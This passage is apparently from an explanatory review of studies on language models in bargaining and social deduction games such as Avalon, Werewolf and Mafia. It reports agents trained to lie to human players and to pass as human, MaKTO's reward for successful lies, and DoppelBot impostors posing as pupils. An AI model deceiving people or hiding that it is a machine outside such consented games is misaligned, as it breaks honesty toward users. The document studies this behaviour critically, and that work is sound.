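The gap did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds, although players had time to see that the supposed AIs bargained like people. It was larger when two of the three players were labelled Human (£0.22 a round) than when two were labelled AI (£0.12).

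Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference. The gap was £0.148 in that case and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent. This agrees with one Osaka result, that people did not offer GPT-5.4 significantly more on average when its earnings could go to a person.

But the Osaka students did accept more of the model's low offers, with acceptance rising from 86% to 98%. *Ultimatum Bargaining*, by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, also found that people treated algorithms much like human opponents, but were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. People may care more about a beneficiary when refusing a deal would destroy that person's money than when deciding how much to ask for.

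Self-interest might also explain the Osaka result. Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI agent's earnings. Those earnings actually came from an AI that had played somebody else, so accepting a low offer could not raise a participant's own pay in this way. Participants who misunderstood the rule might have accepted low offers in the hope of receiving the model's share, though most said afterwards that they had understood it.

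The students knew they were bargaining with a machine, which complicates the comparison between GPT-5.4 and people. They offered the model 3.5 points less than they offered each other. If they had believed it was a person, they might have offered it more and lost some of the advantage they had when they moved first.

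## Can a model find the liars among human players?

Language models working alone are unreliable at spotting human liars in Werewolf and Avalon, and in some tests they do worse than guessing. They do better when a separate program works out the probabilities. The best test so far is of GRAIL, an Avalon agent from Rahimirad and colleagues. Its teams won 10 of 15 games in which people played the liars, but the study was too small, and its players too inexperienced, to show that GRAIL is better than people at finding liars.

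### Turning quest results into probabilities

In the earlier example, two of the five players are Evil, and Alice and Bob's quest failed, as did Carol and Dave's. Of the ten possible pairs of Evil players, only four could have caused both failures: Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, or Bob and Dave. Suppose each Evil player on a quest sabotages it 70% of the time. Each of the four pairs puts one Evil player on each quest, so each would cause both failures with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The four pairs are therefore equally likely, at 25% each. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each belong to two of these pairs, so each has a 50% chance of being Evil, while Eve's chance is 0%.

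Alice and Carol go on a third quest, and it succeeds. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each pair's probability by the chance that this pair would have let the quest succeed, then rescale the results so they add up to one.

| Evil pair | Chance that the quest succeeds | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 5% |
| Alice and Dave | 0.3 | 18% |
| Bob and Carol | 0.3 | 18% |
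| Bob and Dave | 1 | 59% |

The pairs that include Alice add up to about 23%, and the pairs that include Bob add up to about 77%. Carol falls and Dave rises by the same amounts, and Eve stays at zero.

These numbers depend on the 70% sabotage rate. If Evil players always sabotaged, the success would prove that Alice and Carol aren't Evil. If they sabotaged only 40% of the time, the probability that Alice is Evil would fall only to about 38%. So a good player has to know what the rules imply and also how often liars choose not to sabotage, which the rules don't specify.

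Rahimirad and colleagues gave the first half of this puzzle to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work out that Eve must be Good. Larger models solved it, but struggled as games got longer and included conversation between players.

### How GRAIL works

GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language) uses a language model for conversation and a separate component for calculation, as Cicero does.

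GRAIL's calculating component is a factor graph, a set of variables linked by functions that score how well their values fit together. It has a variable for each of the six players' roles, and others for each quest's party, vote and result. One function enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. The others score the evidence about each player.

To get these scores, the researchers trained a small neural network on more than 100,000 games from AvalonLogs and ProAvalon, two online sources that record moves but not chat. The network estimates the probability that a player is Evil from the parties, votes and results so far. It learns from past games how often liars hold back, instead of assuming a figure such as 70%. Its accuracy levelled off at between 2,500 and 5,000 training games.

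The graph then makes the separate estimates consistent. For each player, it compares the best-scoring assignment of roles with that player as Evil to the best-scoring one with that player as Good. In the example, the best assignment with Alice as Evil (Alice and Dave) scores 0.3 and the best with her as Good (Bob and Dave) scores 1, so the estimated probability that she is Evil is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. This matches the full calculation, though the two methods can give different answers in other cases. The researchers call these estimates beliefs.

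GRAIL uses the chat to set each player's starting probability in the graph. The language model takes the current round's messages and GRAIL's latest beliefs as input, and outputs "increase", "decrease" or "same" for each player. GRAIL converts these words into starting probabilities of 50% plus β, 50% minus β and 50%, respectively. The researchers keep β near zero in early rounds and raise it later. They use words instead of numbers because language models handle numbers poorly.

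With a β of 0.1, "increase" sets the starting odds of being Evil at 0.6 to 0.4, which multiplies the final odds by 1.5. Alice's odds would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, and her probability from 23% to 31%. "Decrease" would lower her probability to about 17%. Eve's probability would stay at zero, because 1.5 times zero is zero. In GRAIL itself, only the number of Evil players is an absolute rule, so its probability for Eve could be close to zero but not exactly zero. A persuasive player can therefore shift GRAIL's beliefs somewhat but cannot easily outweigh strong evidence from the quests.

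The best value of β depends on how well the language model reads the chat. In games between models, the "increase" answers of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters identified Evil players with an F-score of 0.47, while the 405-billion version scored 0.73. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 with the small model but made almost no difference with the large one.

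GRAIL then follows fixed rules. It proposes the players with the lowest probability of being Evil. It always approves the first party, and after that it approves a party only if every member's probability of being Evil is below 50%. The language model explains these choices in the chat, writing informally like a college student.

### GRAIL against human liars

The researchers ran 15 sessions with 44 college students. In each session, three people played two games of six-player Avalon, one with GRAIL and one with agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini. Two of the people played Evil, and the third played Good alongside three copies of the agent. One session was a person short, so a fourth agent took the seat. The researchers varied which agent came first so that practice would not favour either.

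The researchers did not tell the players about the agents until afterwards. They ran two sessions at once in the same computer lab so that six people were in the room, and delayed the agents' messages by five to seven seconds to imitate the time a person takes to type.

The Good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The researchers report a p-value of 0.054 for the difference, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but don't name the test. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for counts this small, gives about 0.07. If the two agents were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large about once in every 15 to 20 studies. GRAIL is probably better, but 15 games each are too few to tell by how much.

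The comparison with GRAIL in games with people also used o4-mini, the weaker of two available reasoning models. The researchers chose it because DeepSeek's service was slow and sometimes unresponsive. In games between models, Good teams of DeepSeek-R1 won 71% of the time on average, close to GRAIL's 75%, while o4-mini teams won 40%.

Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. GRAIL may have defeated these players, but the result is weak evidence that it plays better than people. A team with an even chance in every game would win at least 10 of 15 about 15% of the time. More importantly, no all-human Good team played, so nobody knows how often four students would have beaten the same opponents.

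*InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison. It recorded 30 six-player games among experienced players, and the Good side completed its three quests in 22 of them (73%). The quests were easier for Good because those games included Merlin, who knows who is Evil, but the Evil players were also far more practised than Rahimirad and colleagues' students. On this evidence, 67% could be an ordinary result for a competent Good team.

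The win rate also reflects three agents playing on the same side. A party needs four of the six votes, so three agents that vote together can block any party they distrust. Copies of GRAIL apply the same network to the same public evidence, so they will usually agree and avoid the trouble human villagers have coordinating with teammates they can't identify.

The players' votes are better evidence of how well GRAIL spots individual liars, because each game has several votes. GRAIL was more accurate than both the human Good players (p = 0.007) and o4-mini (p = 0.01) at approving all-Good parties and rejecting the others. But the human players were mostly learning the game, with a digital rulebook and a guided tour of the interface, so this is weak evidence of how GRAIL compares with skilled players.

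The human Evil players also rated the helpfulness of their Good opponents' comments from one to five. On average, they gave GRAIL's comments 3.88, other people's 3.57 and o4-mini's 2.95.

Some participants realised during play that they were facing machines. The researchers say several copies of GRAIL in one team tend to repeat themselves, which makes them easy to detect. They don't report how many participants noticed or whether noticing changed how those people played. Each participant also played only one game against GRAIL, so they had little chance to discover habits such as always approving the first party.

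GRAIL plays only the Good side, so the study tested its ability to find liars but not to lie. The study also left out special roles such as Merlin.

### Why was GRAIL less sure about people?

By the last rounds against models, most of GRAIL's estimates of the probability that a player was Evil were close to 0 for Good players and close to 1 for Evil players. Against people, its estimates still separated the two groups but stayed nearer the middle. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than language models.

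The gap may also come from the prompt, which told Evil models to fail every quest by default unless they had a compelling strategic reason not to. The human players had no such instruction and could let a quest succeed to earn trust. In the worked example, the two failures cut the possible Evil pairs from ten to four, while the success only shifted the probabilities among those four. GRAIL therefore has less evidence to reason from when an opponent sabotages fewer quests. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the prompts make the comparison difficult. Running the games again without the default instruction would help show how much of the gap is due to human skill.

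The chat affected GRAIL's beliefs more when it played people. This fits either explanation, since chat matters more when the quests provide less information. It also suggests that the human liars gave away useful information in their messages.

### Testing models on records of human games

Other researchers have asked models to identify the liars in games people had already played. These tests are cheaper than live games and use people's real lies. But the liars can't respond to the model, so the tests measure only detection.

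The results are modestly good in Mafia. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read 28 games between people and name the two mafia members. It named at least one 58.6% of the time and both 12.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% and 2.6% for random guesses. It found at least one in 46% of games after the first day's talk, barely better than guessing, and in 74% after the third day.

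Part of that improvement requires no skill at detecting lies. The mafia never kill their own members, so each night's victim must be innocent. In a ten-player game, eight suspects remain after two nights, and guessing randomly among them would find at least one mafia member 46% of the time. The model still did better than this, but by a smaller margin than over the fixed 40% baseline.

In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found much worse results in Avalon when they asked models for every player's exact role in 21 games between people. With only public information, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct roles an average probability of 14%, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 15% or 16%. All five scored below random guessing, which the paper puts at 27%, although matching six roles at random should give about 22%.

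The researchers' own program scored up to 34%. It uses a language model to translate the chat into statements that a solver can check. The solver throws out any role assignment that contradicts the facts, such as one with no Evil player on a failed quest, then gives more weight to assignments that fit the players' claims and votes. Giving the solver's results to GPT-4o-mini raised that model's score only to 19%.

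The same model also had trouble using facts it already had. It saw 44 Mafia games as a mafia member sees them, with everyone's role known, so its best guesses should all have been right. With the full chat in its prompt, only 77% were.

Xu and colleagues argue that language models lack the kind of reasoning this task needs, and that better models will probably still need a solver. They tested no reasoning models, so their evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. Li and colleagues included reasoning models in a test of 11 models. They recorded one player's private notes during Avalon games, hid the names in the notes and asked the models to fill them in, round by round. DeepSeek-R1 got 50% right and GPT-4o 44%, while several smaller models got between 20% and 25%. Most models did no better when they also received the notes from the previous round, which suggests they made little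 use of how the player's suspicions had developed.

The models inferred roles better when Li and colleagues gave them the player's notes, which contained an experienced person's suspicions. In another test, the models had to fill in the names in a summary that the player wrote after the game. Their accuracy dropped sharply without the notes, while three human experts did well with or without them.

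Results from Werewolf are also mixed. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built a test from more than 100 hours of a televised Werewolf show. It asked models what a player should conclude, say or do at key moments, and counted an answer as right if it matched the choice of the winning side's best player. About half the models scored below 0.50. The score measures agreement with one strong player, though, and a different choice is not always a mistake.

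People don't detect lies reliably either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites meta-analyses in which laypeople did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones, and tended to believe what they heard. Games give players more evidence, including votes and results. Even so, the experienced Evil players in Li and colleagues' games identified Merlin in only 41% of the 22 games where they had to guess, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four Good players.

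Labelled examples and training may help models detect lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model judged statements more accurately after seeing examples marked as lies or truths. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for guessing hidden teams correctly in Avalon, and one of them improved from about 55% to 78%. Rewarding models only for winning did not reliably help. But the training and testing used games between models, and the paper calls one of its curves a placeholder, so it is too early to say whether this training would help against human liars.

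Combining language with calculation also helps in Diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a lie detector on Cicero's position estimates, and it raised far fewer false alarms than a language model alone. On a larger set of games that included Cicero, they checked the detector's warnings against players' final orders and found that 73% were right.

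## Can a model lie to human players without being caught?

Models can sometimes lie to human players without being caught. In two studies of Werewolf, agents playing werewolves won about as often as people did in the same role, and in one of those studies the people were experts. In a third study, people often found the agents suspicious in the werewolf role. All three studies mainly measured which side won, which is only an indirect sign of whether people believed the lies. The agents in this section all use models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may lie better.

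In the game Werewolf, people can expose a lying agent by working out that it is a werewolf or, separately, by recognising that it is a machine. If the roles are dealt at random, a player who is obviously a program is no more likely than anyone else to be a werewolf. An agent that passes for a person can still be voted out because its story makes no sense.

### Lying to people who know which player is the machine

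A predictable liar is easier to catch, and language models can be predictable. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. The model correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but it still favoured rock. On the first night of Werewolf, the werewolves know nothing about the other players, so they should also pick a victim at random. An agent that relied on a language model alone tended to kill Player 0, and an opponent who noticed this could protect Player 0 every time.

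The researchers' own agent plays a seven-player game with two werewolves, a seer, three ordinary villagers and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. A language model sorts the game so far into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and guesses each player's role.
2. The model proposes three different things to do or say.
3. A small neural network picks one of the three. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to wins. Its opponents were copies of itself and agents with fixed styles, such as a quiet werewolf and an aggressive accuser.

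After training, the agent chose its first victim almost evenly at random. It also told some bold lies. In one example, it was a werewolf speaking last, and nobody had claimed to be the seer. Since no one could contradict it before the vote, it claimed to be the seer and accused an innocent player. In another, it voted against its own partner, whom the seer had accused, to look like a villager.

The model also sometimes announced that it was a werewolf, because it had to reason as a werewolf and then speak as a villager. It could claim to be the doctor one day and say the next that it had no information from the night. Xu and colleagues report that choosing among three candidates made such mistakes less common.

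They then recruited 160 people and told them which players were machines. Of these, 140 played in 20 teams of seven. Each team played ten games with only its own members, ten with the trained agent in one seat, and ten with an agent without the trained network in that seat. Each win rate below comes from 100 games.

| Who took the seat | Wins on the villagers' side | Wins as a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
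| A person | 38% | 66% |
| The trained agent | 36% | 67% |
| A language model alone | 29% | 54% |

Werewolves won about two thirds of the games among people, so a 67% win rate is normal for a werewolf and not a sign of exceptional lying. But their win rate did not fall when the agent replaced one of them, even though the villagers knew it was a machine. Their win rate fell by 12 points when the plain language model took the same seat.

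The agent's werewolf partner was always a person, who may have covered for its mistakes. Each figure is also based on 100 games, so two equally good players could easily differ by ten points by chance, and the agent could be noticeably better or worse than a person.

The other 20 people each played ten games with six copies of the agent. They won 28% of their games on the villagers' side and 67% as werewolves. When a seventh copy of the agent took the person's place, it won 30% and 70%. People therefore had no clear advantage over the agents at lying or at spotting lies.

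### Werewolves that people found suspicious

Cicero bases its messages on moves it plans to make, whereas a Werewolf agent has to plan what to pretend. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a separate program called the Thinker. A language model first turns each player's speech into a list of claims about who is who. The Thinker then decides how to vote and what to claim in its next speech, and a second language model writes the speech. A filter turns the draft back into a list of claims and rejects the draft if the claims depart from the Thinker's instructions.

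The researchers trained the Thinker to imitate players in 18,800 recorded human games, then improved it through games against versions of itself. They found werewolves much harder to train to speak well than villagers, so they gave the werewolves five times as many rounds of training.

Ten people who knew the game well ranked about 2,000 speeches by five models without knowing which model had written each one. The models differed most when they spoke as werewolves, mainly because those speeches often revealed the speaker's role. GPT-3.5 tended to incriminate itself even when warned not to, while GPT-4 was better at hiding its role.

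Thirteen people then played 200 games of a nine-player version with three werewolves. Each game had one person and eight agents, four built on GPT-4 and four on a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human speeches. All eight agents used the Thinker.

| Player | All games | Villagers' side | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.5% | 35.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 with the Thinker | 46.9% | 37.3% | 65.0% |
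| Small model with the Thinker | 45.3% | 36.0% | 62.6% |

The figures for all games understate how well people did. Judging by those figures, people were werewolves in about 22% of their games and the agents in about 35%, and werewolves win more often. Within each role, people and agents differ by one to six points, which is too small a gap to mean much with so few people.

Wu and colleagues write that the werewolf agents could fool other agents but that people often found them suspicious, for example because they all voted for the same player. That is a plausible giveaway, since human werewolves usually avoid voting as a block every time. As support, the researchers note that the werewolves won less often once a person joined. In games without people, werewolves using the two models above won 78% and 81% of the time.

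One person among nine players probably didn't cause all of the fall in the werewolves' win rate. The earlier games also included a version of GPT-4 without the Thinker, and Wu and colleagues attribute the werewolves' high win rate in those games mostly to this version's caution about voting and using its powers. They left it out of the games with people, so the werewolves would probably have won less often even without a human player. The researchers' observations of people's suspicions are better evidence, but they don't report how often people voted for a werewolf agent.

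### Can a model fool experts?

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to do the reasoning, talking and voting. Their agent, MaKTO, has 72 billion parameters and plays a nine-player game with three werewolves. The villagers' side includes a seer, a guard and a witch, who has one potion to save a victim and another to poison a suspect.

MaKTO first learned to imitate seventeen experienced players, who played 331 games and wrote down the reason for each decision. It then played many games with a mix of other models, and the researchers labelled 12,000 responses from those games as desirable and 8,000 as unacceptable.

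Most of the labels came from simple rules. For example, poisoning a werewolf was desirable, but poisoning a villager was not. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the speaker survived the vote and unacceptable if the other players voted the speaker out. Another language model checked speeches for claims that contradicted known facts about the game. The training therefore rewarded successful lies, but they were told to models rather than people.

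The model then learned from the labels by a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which gives each response a loss that training tries to reduce:

loss for a desirable response = 0.7 · (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

loss for an unacceptable response = 1.0 · (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

- r is the natural logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability under the model before this training. It is zero at the start, positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
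- z measures how far the model has moved from its starting point on average.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how sharply the loss reacts to a change in r.

Suppose β is 1 and z is 0. At the start, σ(r) is one half, so the loss is 0.35 for a desirable response and 0.5 for an unacceptable one. If the model doubles the probability of the response, r becomes 0.69 and σ(r) becomes two thirds. The loss then falls to 0.23 for a desirable response and rises to 0.67 for an unacceptable one, so training makes desirable responses more likely and unacceptable ones less likely.

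The method suits Werewolf because each response needs only its own label. Many similar methods need a better and a worse response to the same situation, and games rarely produce both. Weighting the 12,000 acceptable responses by 0.7 and the 8,000 unacceptable ones by 1.0 roughly balances the two groups, since 0.7 × 12,000 is 8,400.

#### Twenty games against experts

The researchers recruited 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games of Werewolf. In 20 games, copies of MaKTO played every role on one side and people played the other. MaKTO won seven of ten games as the werewolves and five of ten as the villagers, a 60% win rate overall.

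Because MaKTO played each side ten times, two equally strong teams would win ten games each on average, even if the rules favour one side. An equally strong team would by luck win at least 12 of the 20 games about a quarter of the time. MaKTO's 12 wins are therefore good evidence that it isn't far below these experts, but poor evidence that it is better. MaKTO won seven of its ten games as the werewolves and the humans won five of theirs, but a difference of two games is very weak evidence about who lies better.

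The experts could deceive MaKTO. In one game that Ye and colleagues describe, the human werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night, and the witch wasted her only healing potion on him. He then claimed to be the seer, and three of the six agents believed him and helped the werewolves vote out the real seer. Another agent had noticed a slip. The false seer had mentioned what he would do if he were a werewolf posing as the seer, which a real seer has no reason to think about. The next day the agents changed their minds, voted him out and won.

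In 30 further games, between two and seven people played alongside a random mix of MaKTO and other agents. MaKTO won 61.8% of the time (±8.3 points), and the people averaged 54%, a difference about the size of the reported margin. We also can't tell from these games how much lying contributed to MaKTO's wins, because it played on both sides and had people and other agents as teammates.

#### What does 48.9% mean?

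Ye and colleagues also asked every human player whether each other player was a person or a machine. The players identified MaKTO as a machine 48.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o. The researchers describe 48.9% as below chance and conclude that MaKTO passed the test.

To interpret the 48.9%, we need to know how often the players mistook people for machines. The chance level is 50% for a player who tosses a coin for each judgement, but a player who assumes that everyone is human will identify none of the machines, and one who suspects everyone will identify all of them, though neither can tell the difference.

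If they called 49% of the people machines too, they had no idea which was which. If they called only 10% of the people machines, they were almost five times as likely to suspect MaKTO as a person, and would have been quite good at telling them apart. The researchers do not report this figure. (The F-scores for recognising Cicero had a similar problem, since accusing everybody would have earned a good score.)

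They don't report the number of judgements either. If everyone judged every other player once per game, the 20 games above produced 360 judgements of MaKTO, and 48.9% would be indistinguishable from 50%. The same 14 people also made these judgements repeatedly. Ye and colleagues say the players didn't know beforehand that machines were present, but anyone asked this question will suspect it from then on.

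The comparison between agents is more informative, because the same people judged all of them. They identified MaKTO much less often than GPT-4o, whose style of speaking and voting differed from the players' own. A version of MaKTO trained only to imitate the expert games was identified 53.0% of the time. So MaKTO seems to have learned to sound human mostly by copying human players, with little added by the later training that rewarded successful lies.

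### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao and colleagues compared human and model liars in separate games. They had GPT-4-Turbo read the 28 human Mafia games described in the previous section and 35 games in which ten copies of GPT-4o played each other. After each day's discussion, it tried to name the two mafia members. On average, it named at least one in 52.3% of its attempts on the model games and 58.6% on the human games, and it named both in 8.1% on the model games and 12.6% on the human games. The researchers conclude that models deceive better than people do.

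The evidence for this is weak, even if a model is a good stand-in for a human judge. The 6.3-point gap comes from 111 attempts on model games and 87 on human games, with up to four attempts on the same game, so it could easily be luck. Part of the gap comes from the number of players rather than lying. The model games had slightly more players, so a random guess would find a mafia member 37.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the human games. After the fourth day the result reversed, with seven successes in nine model games and five in eight human games, but these numbers are too small to matter much.

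The model games also have much longer transcripts, averaging about 29,500 words against about 430 for the human games, according to Kao and colleagues. They reject the idea that the long transcripts confused the detector, because it improved as it read more days. But some of that improvement comes from the killings at night, as it did in the human games.

The largest problem with the comparison is that the model liars played among copies of themselves. A GPT-4o mafia member writes like the GPT-4o villagers around it, so its style doesn't reveal its role. Among people it would stand out, as Wu and colleagues' werewolves did. The human players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so they may not have been practised liars.

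### When the lie is being human

In the game DoppelBot, the AI agents' only lie is that they are people, so catching them lying means recognising them as machines. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school pupils played it at a summer camp. Three pupils chatted anonymously with three agents built on GPT-4o mini, each pretending to be one of the pupils. The agents knew the pupils' names and hobbies and copied their writing style. After each 100-second chat, the pupils voted on whom to remove, and a majority could eliminate a player.

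On the first day, 79.3% of the pupils' votes correctly went to a machine impostor. Before the second day's games, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which the researchers used to try to make the impostors more convincing. The impostors' messages became more similar to the pupils' own, but the share of correct votes rose to 86.7%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a pupil who votes at random among the other five players in the first round will pick a machine 60% of the time. Each pupil could also easily spot the impostor claiming to be them, so there was usually one safe vote. The improvement between days is uncertain too. A simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.10, but a more detailed analysis of 215 votes, which allowed for differences between pupils, found a clearer improvement.

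The pupils' tactics changed more than their scores. The share of their messages that were irrelevant or chaotic fell from 37.7% on the first day to 9.0% on the second. The share that tested for something a machine couldn't know rose from 3.0% to 15.4%, and the share that coordinated votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%. One pupil asked what colour the wall was, and also asked an impostor how many people were in the chat. It answered six, although only three of the players were human. Another pupil told everyone not to answer questions, a clever test because a machine may answer anyway.

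These tricks worked because the pupils shared a room, knew one another and knew they were looking for machines. Strangers on the internet would have fewer ways to test for a machine. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, so a stronger one might not fall for some of these tricks.

### Did people play often enough to learn an agent's habits?

In several of these studies they probably did. Dividing the games by the number of people gives a rough idea of how much practice they had:

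| Study | Average practice per person |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, teams of seven | 8 or 9 games with the agent |
| Xu and colleagues, one person with six agents | 10 games |
| Wu and colleagues | about 15 games |
| Ye and colleagues | about 6 games against a full MaKTO team, plus the mixed games |
| Schumacher and colleagues | games on two days |

But only the study of pupils compares earlier games with later ones. The win rates in the Werewolf studies are averages over all games, so they might not show a decline. If Xu and colleagues' agent had won 75% of its early games as a werewolf and 59% of its late ones, its average would still be 67%. The researchers played each team's 30 games in random order, so they could compare early and late games fairly without a new experiment.

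Wu and colleagues go too far when they take their results as a sign that the agents had no weaknesses people could exploit. A person who worked out that the werewolves voted together had only one of the nine votes and could share the discovery only with agents. Ye and colleagues' experts were better placed because up to six of them played on the same side, but six games gave them little chance to learn the habits of an opponent they may not have known was a machine.

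## What do models do when people change tactics or try to exploit them?

Language models respond when an opponent changes tactics, but often in ways that hurt them. In repeated games, GPT-4 refused to cooperate ever again after a single betrayal. A shop agent that ran on Claude gave in too easily, and its customers talked it into giving stock away. These agents later did better mostly because people had changed their instructions or given them new tools.

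It therefore matters whether the model adapted during play, its developers changed it afterwards, or only the people adapted, by learning what works against an agent that stays the same.

### The cost of forgiving too little or too much

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these points for each round:

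| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8 each | 0 for you, 10 for them |
| You defect | 10 for you, 0 for them | 5 each |

Defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 80 points each, while two who always defect earn 50. So in the repeated game, called the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by keeping the other cooperating.

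Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, but defects by mistake in the first round. A player who never forgives earns nothing in that round, 10 points in the second while the opponent still cooperates, and 5 in each of the last eight, for a total of 50. A player who overlooks the mistake earns nothing in the first round and 8 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 72.

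A player who always forgives earns nothing in ten rounds against an opponent who always defects, whereas one who starts defecting in the second round earns 45.

If an opponent defects once and then cooperates whatever happens, a player who never forgives does better than one who overlooks the defection. The unforgiving player earns 10 points in each of nine rounds, or 90 in total, while the forgiving player earns 72. The best response to a betrayal therefore depends on whether the opponent retaliates.

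### GPT-4 holds a grudge

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models, all from 2023 or earlier, play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but when a program defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the program cooperated in every later round.

As in the last example above, GPT-4 earned 18 points more by holding the grudge than it would have by forgiving. But the program earned 72 fewer, so the pair earned 54 fewer in total.

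The researchers point out that constant defection is also the equilibrium when both players know the game lasts ten rounds. Both should defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. The same then applies to the ninth round, and so on back to the first. GPT-4 probably did not work this out, since it started by cooperating. It also played the same way when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue, whereas people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

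GPT-4 kept defecting after its opponent defected once, under nearly every wording of the game that the researchers tried. It cooperated again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. When they told it that this opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start, which is the most profitable reply.

GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One player gets 10 points from the first option and 7 from the second, and the other gets the reverse. People often end up alternating between the two. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated, it always chose the option that scored higher for it, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, that would give GPT-4 50 points, compared with 85 if it had taken turns.

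When the researchers asked the model to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from the fifth round on, but its own choices didn't change. It began to alternate only when they had it predict the program's move before choosing its own.

#### Did this help with people?

The researchers then recruited 195 people to play ten rounds of each game. They told participants that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version, and others played the version that predicted their move before choosing its own.

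In the turn-taking game, people matched choices more often with the version that predicted first, and they earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with that version, but people's scores did not differ detectably between the two. People were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human.

The ordinary GPT-4 adapted only once during play in the prisoner's dilemma, when it started to retaliate. Its turn-taking improved because the researchers changed how they asked for its moves. Nobody played another person, so the experiment can't show whether either version coordinates as well as a human partner would.

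GPT-4 also had to answer each round with a single letter, so the ordinary version had no room to reason before choosing. Many current models reason first by default, which might fix the turn-taking problem without special instructions but might not make them more forgiving. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* found that, in games among models only, models with explicit reasoning cooperated less, and groups with more of them earned less together.

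GPT-4's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is unusual. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games, and concludes that models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one of these studies, a simulated market, models also varied less from one another than people did. If that holds more widely, someone who has learned how one copy of a model behaves can predict the other copies fairly well.

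### Opponents who switch strategy midway

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested how quickly a model adapts when its opponent changes strategy. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against programs that switched strategy partway through, for example from cooperating to defecting. Ten people took the same test. The paper reports that the model took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch and people took 5.4.

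These figures are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. They fit its abstract, which says models rival or surpass people at adapting, but its introduction concludes the opposite. The paper also concludes that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, although its results list 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model.

The payoffs look wrong too. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points a round and mutual cooperation earned 3, so a model that cooperated in 66.8% of rounds could average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5, or about 3.7 points, even if its opponent always cooperated. The paper reports an average of 4.01. The cooperation rate and the average payoff could both be right only if they cover different rounds.

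The meaning of "recover" is also unclear. After a cooperative opponent started to defect, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. But cooperating with a constant defector earned nothing in this game, while defecting earned 1 point a round. If recovery means cooperating as much as before, a quick recovery could mean that the opponent was exploiting the model. Because of this ambiguity and because it had only ten human participants, the study is poor evidence about whether people or models adapt faster.

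*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines how a model adapted over thirty rounds against programs with fixed strategies. The researchers did not tell the model the game's name or the opponent's strategy. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they estimated how strongly it favoured the idea that the opponent always cooperates, and how likely it was to defect. In an example from the 14th round, the chance of defection rose sharply once the model had settled on the idea that its opponent always cooperates.

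This is a sensible way to score points, because an opponent who always cooperates never punishes anyone, but it would hurt a generous human partner. The model here only had to learn an opponent's fixed habit, which is easier than noticing that a habit has changed.

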